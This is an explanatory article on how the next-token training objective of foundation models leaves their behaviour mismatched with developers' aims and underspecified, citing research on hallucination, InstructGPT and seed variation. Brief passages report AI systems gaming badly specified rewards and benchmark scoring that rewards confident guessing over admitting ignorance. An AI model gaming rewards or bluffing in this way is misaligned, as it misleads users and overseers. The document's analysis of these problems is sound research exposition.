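# Foundation models: why their training objective leaves behaviour underspecified and hard to control

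## What is a foundation model, and how does it become a usable system?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on a very broad body of data and then adapted, by its developers or others, to many uses. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are the best-known kind; others work on images, video, speech or protein sequences. A language model gets its wide abilities from training on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of text. That task leaves open most of what a user would call the model's behaviour, such as whether it answers a question or continues with more questions, how much it writes and what it refuses. Developers try to settle these later with further training and written instructions.

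The term "foundation model" dates from 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. More than a hundred people at Stanford University contributed to the report. In self-supervision, the target to predict comes from the data itself, such as the next word of a page, so no human annotator has to supply it. The definition does not require self-supervision, and it sets no minimum model size. The report's examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which relates images to text.

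### A name for something unfinished

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes several weeks of debate over the name "foundation model" and a tournament among the candidates, which included "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". "Language model" was too narrow, since the class also includes models of images, code and molecules. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining, and the Stanford report adds that the term would not convey to people outside machine learning why the change mattered. "General-purpose model" came closer because it conveys that one model serves many tasks, but Bommasani and colleagues rejected it because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation. "Task-agnostic model" described how the model is trained, but not the consequences for people building applications.

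"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" uses "foundation" in the builder's sense of something that is laid first and is of little use on its own. The word was also preferred to "foundational" because one can speak of shaky foundations, and the report conceded that nobody could yet say whether these ones were trustworthy.

Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, objected that only the term "foundation model" was new, because researchers had long trained big networks on a great deal of data and then fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on smaller, chosen datasets. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, pointed to his own group's work from 2014. The objection is fair about technique, and the Stanford report had already acknowledged that deep networks and self-supervised learning had both existed for decades. It based its case for a new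 term on scale and on how far practice had shifted. The term has stuck. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Bommasani among its main contributors, still defines these models by broad pretraining followed by adaptation. Legislators have also written their own definitions.

### Why unlabeled data won

Transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, began in deep learning with labelled images. The standard dataset, ImageNet-1K, holds about a million images in 1,000 categories. Malik's group trained a network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it to detect objects in a different dataset, PASCAL. This worked well, but the labels cost money, and Bommasani and colleagues identify that cost as the practical limit on the benefits of such pretraining.

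Text offered a way around this limit. Word embeddings, the first widely used products of self-supervision on language, gave each word a list of numbers learned from raw text. Each word had the same list in every sentence, so, as Schneider (2022) points out in *Foundation models in brief*, "bank" was represented the same way whether it meant a riverbank or a bank on a high street. Later models represented words in context. Google's BERT (2018) was trained to restore words that had been removed from sentences. The removed word serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Bommasani and colleagues see this as a turning point that was as much social as technical, because self-supervised language modelling was one subfield of language processing before 2019 and nearly everyone in the field built on it afterwards.

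OpenAI's GPT-3 changed how models are adapted to new tasks. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could give it a new task without further training by describing the task in a prompt in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples. This ability is called in-context learning. Schneider gives the example of the prompt "4+5 =", which GPT-3 could complete although nobody had trained it on a mathematics task. Its accuracy fell below 80 per cent with three-digit numbers.

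Bommasani and colleagues use the word "emergence" for behaviour of this sort, which training induces implicitly and nobody explicitly constructs. In early machine learning, they write, the way to perform a task emerged from examples. In deep learning, the intermediate features used for prediction emerged as well. In foundation models, whole functions emerge, including in-context learning, which OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor foreseen. Other writers call an ability emergent when it appears abruptly as models grow. The first sense, which concerns where a behaviour came from, is the one relevant to control, because a developer who never wrote a behaviour down has no specification to check it against.

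Unlabelled data is cheaper than labelled data, and predicting parts of the input is also a richer task than choosing from a fixed list of labels, as the Stanford report also argues. Even so, self-supervision lost out to labelled data for a decade after dominating deep learning in its early days, around 2006. Even the most permissive crawl of the internet needs selection and filtering, so "broad data" always reflects human choices.

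The same approach works with other kinds of data. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet, and Schneider reports that it matched systems trained on ImageNet-1K without training on that collection. Developers later used CLIP alongside the image generator Dall-E 2 to rank candidate pictures by how well they fit the user's description, which was not its training task. Developers of speech recognisers likewise start with a large body of audio alone and add transcriptions afterwards. The approach has been harder to apply in robotics because there is no comparable store of raw data in the right form for learning physical tasks.

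### From raw text to a product

Most companies publish little about how they train their models. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

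| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural text | 5.9 trillion tokens (the larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion) |
| Midtraining | The best of the pretraining text, plus mathematics, code, question-answering and instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens (smaller model), 100 billion (larger) |
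| Post-training | Demonstrations, preference pairs and tasks with rewards | about 45 billion tokens for the whole family |

The post-training figure comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which compares the amount of data used at each stage. Post-training data make up less than one per cent of the total for the 7-billion-parameter model. Another open model in the same comparison was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, so post-training accounted for about a third of one per cent of its data.

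The proportion is different when measured in calendar time. For the first version of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the work up to the end of base training took about 47 days, and post-training took 9. Ettinger and colleagues spent much of those nine days running each post-training stage several times with different settings, because there isn't yet enough theory, especially for reinforcement learning, to predict which settings will suit a given base model.

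In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, an average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Midtraining continues with the same objective on higher-quality data. For Olmo 3, these data deliberately include instructions and "thinking traces", or written-out chains of reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training. The result of midtraining is the base model. A 2025 base model has therefore already seen a fair number of worked answers, and the distinction between it and an assistant is less sharp than it is usually drawn.

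Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict text, but it now trains on demonstrations, each a request followed by a good response. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as essentially unchanged, except that a question now leads it more strongly towards an answer. Preference training comes next. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result and assign the reward.

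Ettinger and colleagues further trained one base model in several of these ways. Olmo 3 Think produces a long passage of reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly. A research variant, RL-Zero, is made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The base model's own training did not determine which of these it would become.

After post-training, the model's parameters stay fixed, but developers continue to shape its behaviour. A company that builds a product usually places a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets out the assistant's role, tone and limits, before the user's words. It may also filter toxic output, restrict what the output can contain, or check each answer against retrieved documents. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish adaptation in research, which produces a new model, from adaptation for deployment, which produces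 a system with the model as one component.

### What a base model does with a question

If someone types "What is the capital of Norway?", an assistant replies that it is Oslo and stops. A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Sweden?" and then a similar question about Denmark. This is because the training data contain lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* notes, and in such a list a question is most likely to be followed by another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that untuned models tend to repeat the question, invent further ones, add background, or answer in a form that people find unhelpful.

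The model may still have the answer. The same paper reports that a simple template containing the instructions consistently got responses from base models without further training. The template makes the text look like a document in which an answer comes next.

Developers of chat products reserve special tokens to mark who is speaking, because plain labels such as "User:" would be ambiguous whenever a user's question contained them. These tokens mean nothing to a model that has not been trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the prompts had to be replaced with an ordinary sentence asking it to answer the following question. Other base models may handle the format better, particularly if their midtraining data included chat transcripts.

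Base models and assistants also differ in how the length of an output relates to its predictability. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of three models by correlating the length of each output with its average uncertainty per token. The correlation was negative in the base models, meaning that longer outputs tended to be more predictable, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation. On coding tasks, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B rose from −0.66 to 0.25, though for Qwen3-8B on mathematics it rose only from −0.19 to about 0.04. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model when to elaborate and when to stop, as well as what to write. A base model has learned where documents tend to end, which is a poor guide to how long an answer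 a user needs.

### Three senses of "objective"

Whether the base model in the Norway example failed at its objective depends on which of three things "objective" refers to.

**The training loss** is the quantity that training reduces. In pretraining it is the penalty on next-token predictions, so following one quiz question with another may score very well. Preference training instead uses a comparison between responses, and reinforcement learning uses a reward. A computer can calculate each of these quantities.

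**The developer's intention** is what the developer wants training to achieve. Ettinger and colleagues say they want their base model to be a strong foundation for many general capabilities, from which post-training can easily draw out thinking, tool use and instruction following. The pretraining loss has no term for any of these goals. The Stanford report describes pretraining as a surrogate task, often just a means to an end. The developer's intention influences pretraining mainly through the choice of data and the benchmarks that the Olmo team used to decide which data to keep.

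**The apparent goal** of a finished model is what an observer would say it is trying to do. The base model seems to be writing a quiz, and the assistant seems to be trying to help. This description summarises the model's behaviour and can help predict it, but it doesn't establish whether anything inside the model corresponds to a goal. The apparent goal may match the developer's intention in every test so far and still differ from it in other situations.

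Two different problems follow. Objective mismatch occurs when training rewards something other than what the developer wants. For example, a model that predicts text well may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Underspecification occurs when many models satisfy the same training objective equally well but behave differently in situations the objective did not test. Their apparent goals can then differ even though their losses are the same. A better objective may remove a mismatch and still leave behaviour underspecified, because more than one model can satisfy that objective too.

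## What does the pretraining objective ask for, and how does that differ from what developers want?

Objective mismatch is already visible in the formula for the pretraining loss. For a language model the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | cᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the training text, and the sum runs over all of them. The i-th token is yᵢ, and its context cᵢ is the text before it that the model can take in. The model q gives yᵢ the probability q(yᵢ | cᵢ) in that context. With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. The average over all N tokens is called cross-entropy.

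### The minimum of the loss

Suppose that one context c occurs many times in the text, with various continuations. Write p(y | c) for the share of those occurrences in which the next token is y. The average loss at that context is −Σ p log q, where the sum now runs over every possible next token. Subtracting and adding Σ p log p splits it into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and equals zero only when q matches p for every token. It is never negative because log z is at most z − 1 for any positive number z. Setting z = q/p shows that the negative of the divergence is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero.

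The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the text's own conditional distribution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the same optimum for whole documents, and add that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to reach it. Most long contexts occur only once, so a real model has to estimate their continuations from similar passages. Training still pushes the model towards that distribution. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text and has no term for whether the text is right.

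### A myth on six pages in ten

Suppose that 60 per cent of the web pages that answer a certain question repeat a myth, and 40 per cent give the truth. For simplicity, assume that each answer is a single token and that nothing earlier on the page indicates which answer is coming. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the truth and 0.01 to the myth has an average loss of −0.6 log 0.01 − 0.4 log 0.99, or about 2.77 nats. Other models compare with it as follows.

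| Probability of the myth | Probability of the truth | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.848 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.767 |

The best predictor matches the 60–40 split, so its loss is the entropy of that split, 0.673 nats. The truthful model's loss is about four times as high. A model that is nearly certain of the myth also has a lower loss than the truthful model, because it makes confident wrong predictions on 40 pages in a hundred, while the truthful model makes them on 60. A model that ruled the myth out completely would have an infinite loss. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not change this ranking.

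A chatbot that drew its answers at random from the best predictor's probabilities would repeat the myth six times in ten. If it always gave the most likely answer, it would repeat the myth every time.

This is a mismatch rather than underspecification, because the best predictor gets a clearly lower loss than the truthful model developers want.

The example assumes that the page gives no clue about which answer will follow, but real pages give plenty. Suppose that half of the pages come from reference sites, where 70 per cent give the truth, and half from forums, where 10 per cent do. The overall split is still 60–40. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of page and predicts the right proportions for each has an average loss of 0.468 nats instead of 0.673. Training therefore favours a model that has learned both answers and which sort of writer gives each. Such a model can give the truthful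 answer when the context resembles a reference site. But a user who types only the question hasn't supplied that context, and nothing in the loss favours treating the question as if it came from a careful page.

### What the text leaves unmarked

Self-supervised training avoids the expense of labelling data, but it also gives up the information labels provide about what the model should output. Web pages record only what people wrote, and the model is trained to reproduce each page in proportion to how often similar pages occur.

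Developers often want a model to know about a kind of text without producing it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the best in its training data, which may be rare. The paper makes the same point about a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Nothing in a file of buggy code marks it as something to understand but not imitate.

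Bommasani and colleagues extend the point from facts to behaviour. The training text includes persuasive writing, and a model that learns to predict it well may acquire a general ability to reason and argue, which a suitable context can then bring out. They also imagine a robot that learns by imitating people in videos. If some of the videos show boxing matches, the robot may try to punch its operator. Both cases are hypothetical, but they follow from the objective, because a model that predicts purposeful behaviour well has to be able to continue it.

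The training text also doesn't indicate who the model's output is for. A page for hospital pharmacists and a page for parents may give different doses of the same medicine, and each may be right for its readers. The model is trained on both pages, but neither contains information about the person who will later ask a chatbot for the dose.

Finally, the formula gives every token the same weight, 1/N. If the model halves its probability for the correct token, the sum rises by 0.69 nats whether that token is the figure in a dose or an adjective in a restaurant review. A subject's weight in the loss therefore depends on how much of the corpus covers it. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and in a corpus that large, a safety manual of 100,000 tokens gets about one part in 59 million of the total weight. A developer can change that share by repeating or removing documents, but the formula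 still doesn't account for the consequences of an error.

### How researchers have described the mismatch

AI safety research had long dealt with a different version of the problem, in which a developer may specify a reward for reinforcement learning badly, so that the system finds an unintended way to score well. Developers do not specify the behaviour they want in pretraining, so the safety chapter of the 2021 Stanford report treats the problem as needing fresh thought for foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues write there that a language model may learn to predict the next word of every document "regardless of veracity", while its users may want only true or helpful text.

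A year later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured the gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To produce InstructGPT, they trained GPT-3 further on demonstrations written by contractors and on the contractors' rankings of its outputs. The contractors then compared outputs from the two models on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training.

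The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had the same basic architecture. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions. GPT-3 therefore did worse partly because a request alone did not bring out what it could already do.

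The models are long obsolete, but the comparison matters historically because it distinguished predicting text well from being a good assistant. The large GPT-3 was the better predictor but the worse assistant. OpenAI had hired and screened the judges, which might have biased the result, but other contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also note that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

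Some of the mismatch remained in the same experiments. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, GPT-3 made things up 41 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 21 per cent. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, which often leads to misinformation and toxicity, and describes post-training as the solution. The InstructGPT figures suggest that post-training reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

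Rafailov and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. They attribute the difficulty of precise control to the "completely unsupervised nature" of the training, which includes no human judgement about which outputs are better. They see the task as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. They present this explanation as the motive for their preference training method and do not test it.

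The most recent statement is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, on which more than a hundred experts worked. They say the mathematical objective often captures only part of what developers intend, and they list this among the gaps in scientific understanding that make AI hard to govern. Their example compares next-word prediction with the goal of a product that efficiently gives accurate and helpful information, and they conclude that the two aims "only partially align". That wording is milder than OpenAI's and describes the objective more accurately. Good prediction largely coincides with good answers where most pages are right and helpful, but not where the pages are wrong, careless or meant for someone else.

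### False answers from true text

The myth in the example came from pages that were wrong, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce false statements even if every page were right. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

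Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and build a test in which half of the items come from the error-free training distribution and half are random errors. Use the language model as the judge. It passes a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, the result is

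err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's output that is erroneous. The term err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the test, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's statements clear the threshold and how often statements from the training distribution do.

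Training with cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. When both subtracted terms are small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must also generate false ones. A base model that made no such errors would have to be badly calibrated, so it would not be at a minimum of the loss.

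The pretraining objective can favour guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a page states the birthday of someone about whom the model has no information. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is log 365, or 5.9 nats. If it puts 0.99 on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. The second loss is higher because whoever wrote the page knew the date and stated it. But a model that spreads its probability evenly will be wrong 364 times in 365 when it has to produce a date.

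The theory also yields an estimate of how often this happens. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), studied arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. The rate of hallucination on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of using the proportion of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much has not been seen at all.

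Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear several times, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. References to books and articles tend to appear more than once, so made-up references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, must have some other explanation.

Kalai and colleagues suggest several other sources of error:

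- The model may be a poor fit for the task. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A token can hold several letters, which makes counting awkward. A related model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted one.
- A question may be unlike anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.
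- Some problems are computationally intractable, like decrypting a well-encrypted message.
- The training text may contain errors, and the model may repeat them, as with the myth.

In principle, post-training could correct much of this by teaching a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They say hallucination persists because of how developers evaluate models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score such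 a reply below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80 per cent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it would do better to abstain and score zero. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess has an expected score of 0.8.

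Kalai and colleagues prove the link between calibration and error for any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it predicts text one word at a time. They support their claim about evaluations with an argument from incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but they do not train models under both kinds of scoring to see how far hallucination falls. If they are right, developers have added a second mismatch to the one in pretraining, by selecting models that score well on tests when they want models that give reliable information.

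### The case for an open objective

Developers know about these problems and still pretrain on next-token prediction, mainly because the objective isn't specific to any task, which makes the resulting model useful for many. A loss that rewarded only true answers to questions would teach a model little about writing a story, translating a letter or finding a fault in a program. A developer would need to know every use in advance to write a loss for each.

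The InstructGPT experiments offer some evidence that a long list of well-defined tasks is a poor match for what people want from a model. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6 per cent asked for open-ended writing, 11.2 per cent for brainstorming and 3.5 per cent for classification, a staple of academic benchmarks. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached. In comparisons with a baseline trained on the contractors' demonstrations, the FLAN version won about 30 per cent of the time, the T0 version about 27 per cent and InstructGPT 73 per cent.

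Training for the contractors' preferences also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and the contractors liked the outputs just as well. Continued training on the pretraining objective evidently preserved abilities that training on preferences alone had weakened.

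The myth example supports the same argument. A model trained without the myth could not recognise it in a user's question or explain what was wrong with it. The loss that penalises the truthful model also makes a model learn both the myth and the correct answer, and later training can then favour one of them.

This reply explains why developers accept the mismatch, but it doesn't remove it. It also doesn't show that weighting every token equally is the best way to get a general model, because the comparisons with FLAN and T0 concern what to do after pretraining, not what to replace it with. The case for the open objective rests mainly on its success in practice, since there is little theory to support it. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues said the field's core theoretical problem was to explain why training on one distribution, with a loss that may involve no labels, should lead to good performance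 on different tasks after adaptation.

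## Can two models with the same training loss behave differently?

Epidemic forecasting is a simple example of underspecification. In the standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so a forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. An infection with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the forecaster can't tell from the early counts which is spreading. But the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak if people stay infectious for ten days, and less than 5 per cent if they stay infectious for two.

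In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this model to introduce the problem. In their simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

### The set of equally good models

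The formal definition covers any system that learns a predictor f, which maps an input x to an output y. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the penalty for one prediction. The risk of f is its expected penalty over the distribution P from which the training data come:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A training pipeline searches a class F of possible predictors for one with low risk, then checks it on held-out examples from the same distribution. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of predictors that the pipeline could return with similar, near-optimal risk. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many distinct predictors. Because the pipeline selects only for low risk, which one it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. The seed is a number that sets the network's starting parameters, the order of its training data, or both.

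For a language model, x is the context and y is the next token, so the risk is the expected pretraining loss. A large F* is a problem only when its members behave differently in use, as they can on inputs that P rarely or never produces.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the model that best predicts the training data performs badly in the application. Their example is a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label, and any model that ignored it would have scored worse. Every well-trained model would share this fault. The myth that appears on six in ten web pages is similar, because every good predictor of those pages reproduces it.

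Retraining with new seeds can help to distinguish the two problems, because a structural fault returns each time, whereas an underspecified behaviour varies from run to run. Correcting a structural fault means changing the objective or the data, which may worsen the score on the original task. If the behaviour is underspecified, F* may already contain a model that behaves well, and the developer needs a way to select it.

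D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation by retraining models with small changes, such as a new random seed, and then running stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not test. Fifty copies of one image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Underspecification accounts for the wider spread, but not for the lower average, which reflects a weakness the copies share.

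### A hundred versions of BERT

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times on the same text, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times for each task, again changing only the seed, which gave them 100 predictors per task.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The predictors did about equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The stress test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking". If the two scores differ, the predictor associates the profession with a gender. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

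Another task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but on sentences whose wording settled the answer without stereotypes, the correlation between their answers and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of model.

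A developer could not have found the less stereotyped predictors by choosing the most accurate ones, because accuracy was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender. The rank correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, especially for pronouns, where predictors made from the same pretrained model tended to cluster.

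D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses words or sentences to fill a gap. The benchmark scores whether the model avoids nonsense and whether it prefers stereotypes. The five models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the range across the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

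The same pattern appeared in natural language inference, where a predictor has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 predictors scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test, but they varied much more on stress tests for shortcuts. For instance, a predictor may have learned that sentences with many words in common usually follow from one another, which would lead it to infer "the judge thanked the lawyer" from "the lawyer thanked the judge". Accuracy on the standard test had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, a test built to catch such shortcuts. It was a better guide to accuracy on tests with spelling errors, where the correlation was about 0.4.

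The evidence for variation between pretraining runs comes from five models, which are small by present standards. The case study's main evidence that they are equally good is their similar accuracy after fine-tuning. The study measures stereotypes and shortcuts in classifiers, not how an assistant behaves. The MultiBERTs (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2022) later added 25 runs of a smaller BERT, with different starting parameters and data order. A subsequent literature review cites them as evidence that a model's associative biases can vary far more than its loss.

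D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. Researchers need to test models trained with several random seeds to draw conclusions about an architecture or a training method.

### One token in a billion

Professions and pronouns are common in training text. The cases that matter most to a developer may be far rarer, such as the word "not" in a warning against combining two particular medicines. Suppose that two models make identical predictions except on one token in a billion. On those tokens, one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 nats, and the other gives it 0.0034, for a penalty of 5.69. The difference is 5 nats, but spread over a billion tokens it changes the average loss by

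5 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000000005 nats,

or five billionths of a nat. The worse model could make this up by raising its probability for the correct token everywhere else by a factor of 1.000000005. The two models would then have the same loss, though one of them almost always leaves out the warning.

No practical test of average loss would reveal the difference. Suppose the two models' penalties on an ordinary token differ by about 0.1 nats in either direction, with no difference on average. In a test of 10 million independent tokens, chance alone would separate their average losses by about 0.00003 nats, roughly 6,000 times too much to detect the difference. The test would also have only about a 1% chance of including a critical token. Reducing the sampling error to five billionths of a nat would take 400 trillion tokens, about 68 times as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

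A model can still learn a rare fact, since one token in a billion is about 5,900 tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. But the fact's rarity limits what a developer can conclude from the average loss. Testing the warning directly would reveal the 5-nat difference at once, but the developer would first have to think of that test.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Two models that differ only on contexts that never occur in the training distribution have exactly the same training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *Position* on this fact. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single out one solution. Language models that predict each token from the ones before it are not identifiable in general, so even a model with the lowest possible loss on new text may have properties that the loss did not determine. Reizinger and colleagues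 examine three such properties: how a model extends a rule to prompts that cannot occur in the training distribution, whether it learns from examples in the prompt, and how well it responds to fine-tuning.

Suppose a model is trained on a language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb. These sentences obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the prompt bbaab, which already breaks the second rule and so has zero probability in the training distribution. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding one more a. The loss doesn't favour that continuation over any other, because it averages only over text that can occur in the training distribution.

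Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this language with 20 different seeds. They also trained two variations with extra examples that began with impossible prompts. The numbers matched in the extra examples for the "oracle" version and differed in those for the "adversarial" version. They then gave all the models impossible prompts of eight letters.

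| Training | Loss on valid text | Impossible prompts completed with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The three rows have slightly different losses and, because of the additional examples, come from different training pipelines. They show that models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently, but not that ordinary training would produce a model that scores zero. The variation within the standard row, where single runs ranged from 34 to 63 per cent, is the clearest evidence of underspecification in the strict sense. An untrained network scored zero, so standard training produced a good deal of extrapolation that the loss did not reward. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, optimiser or earlier training makes one solution more likely than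 another that fits equally well.

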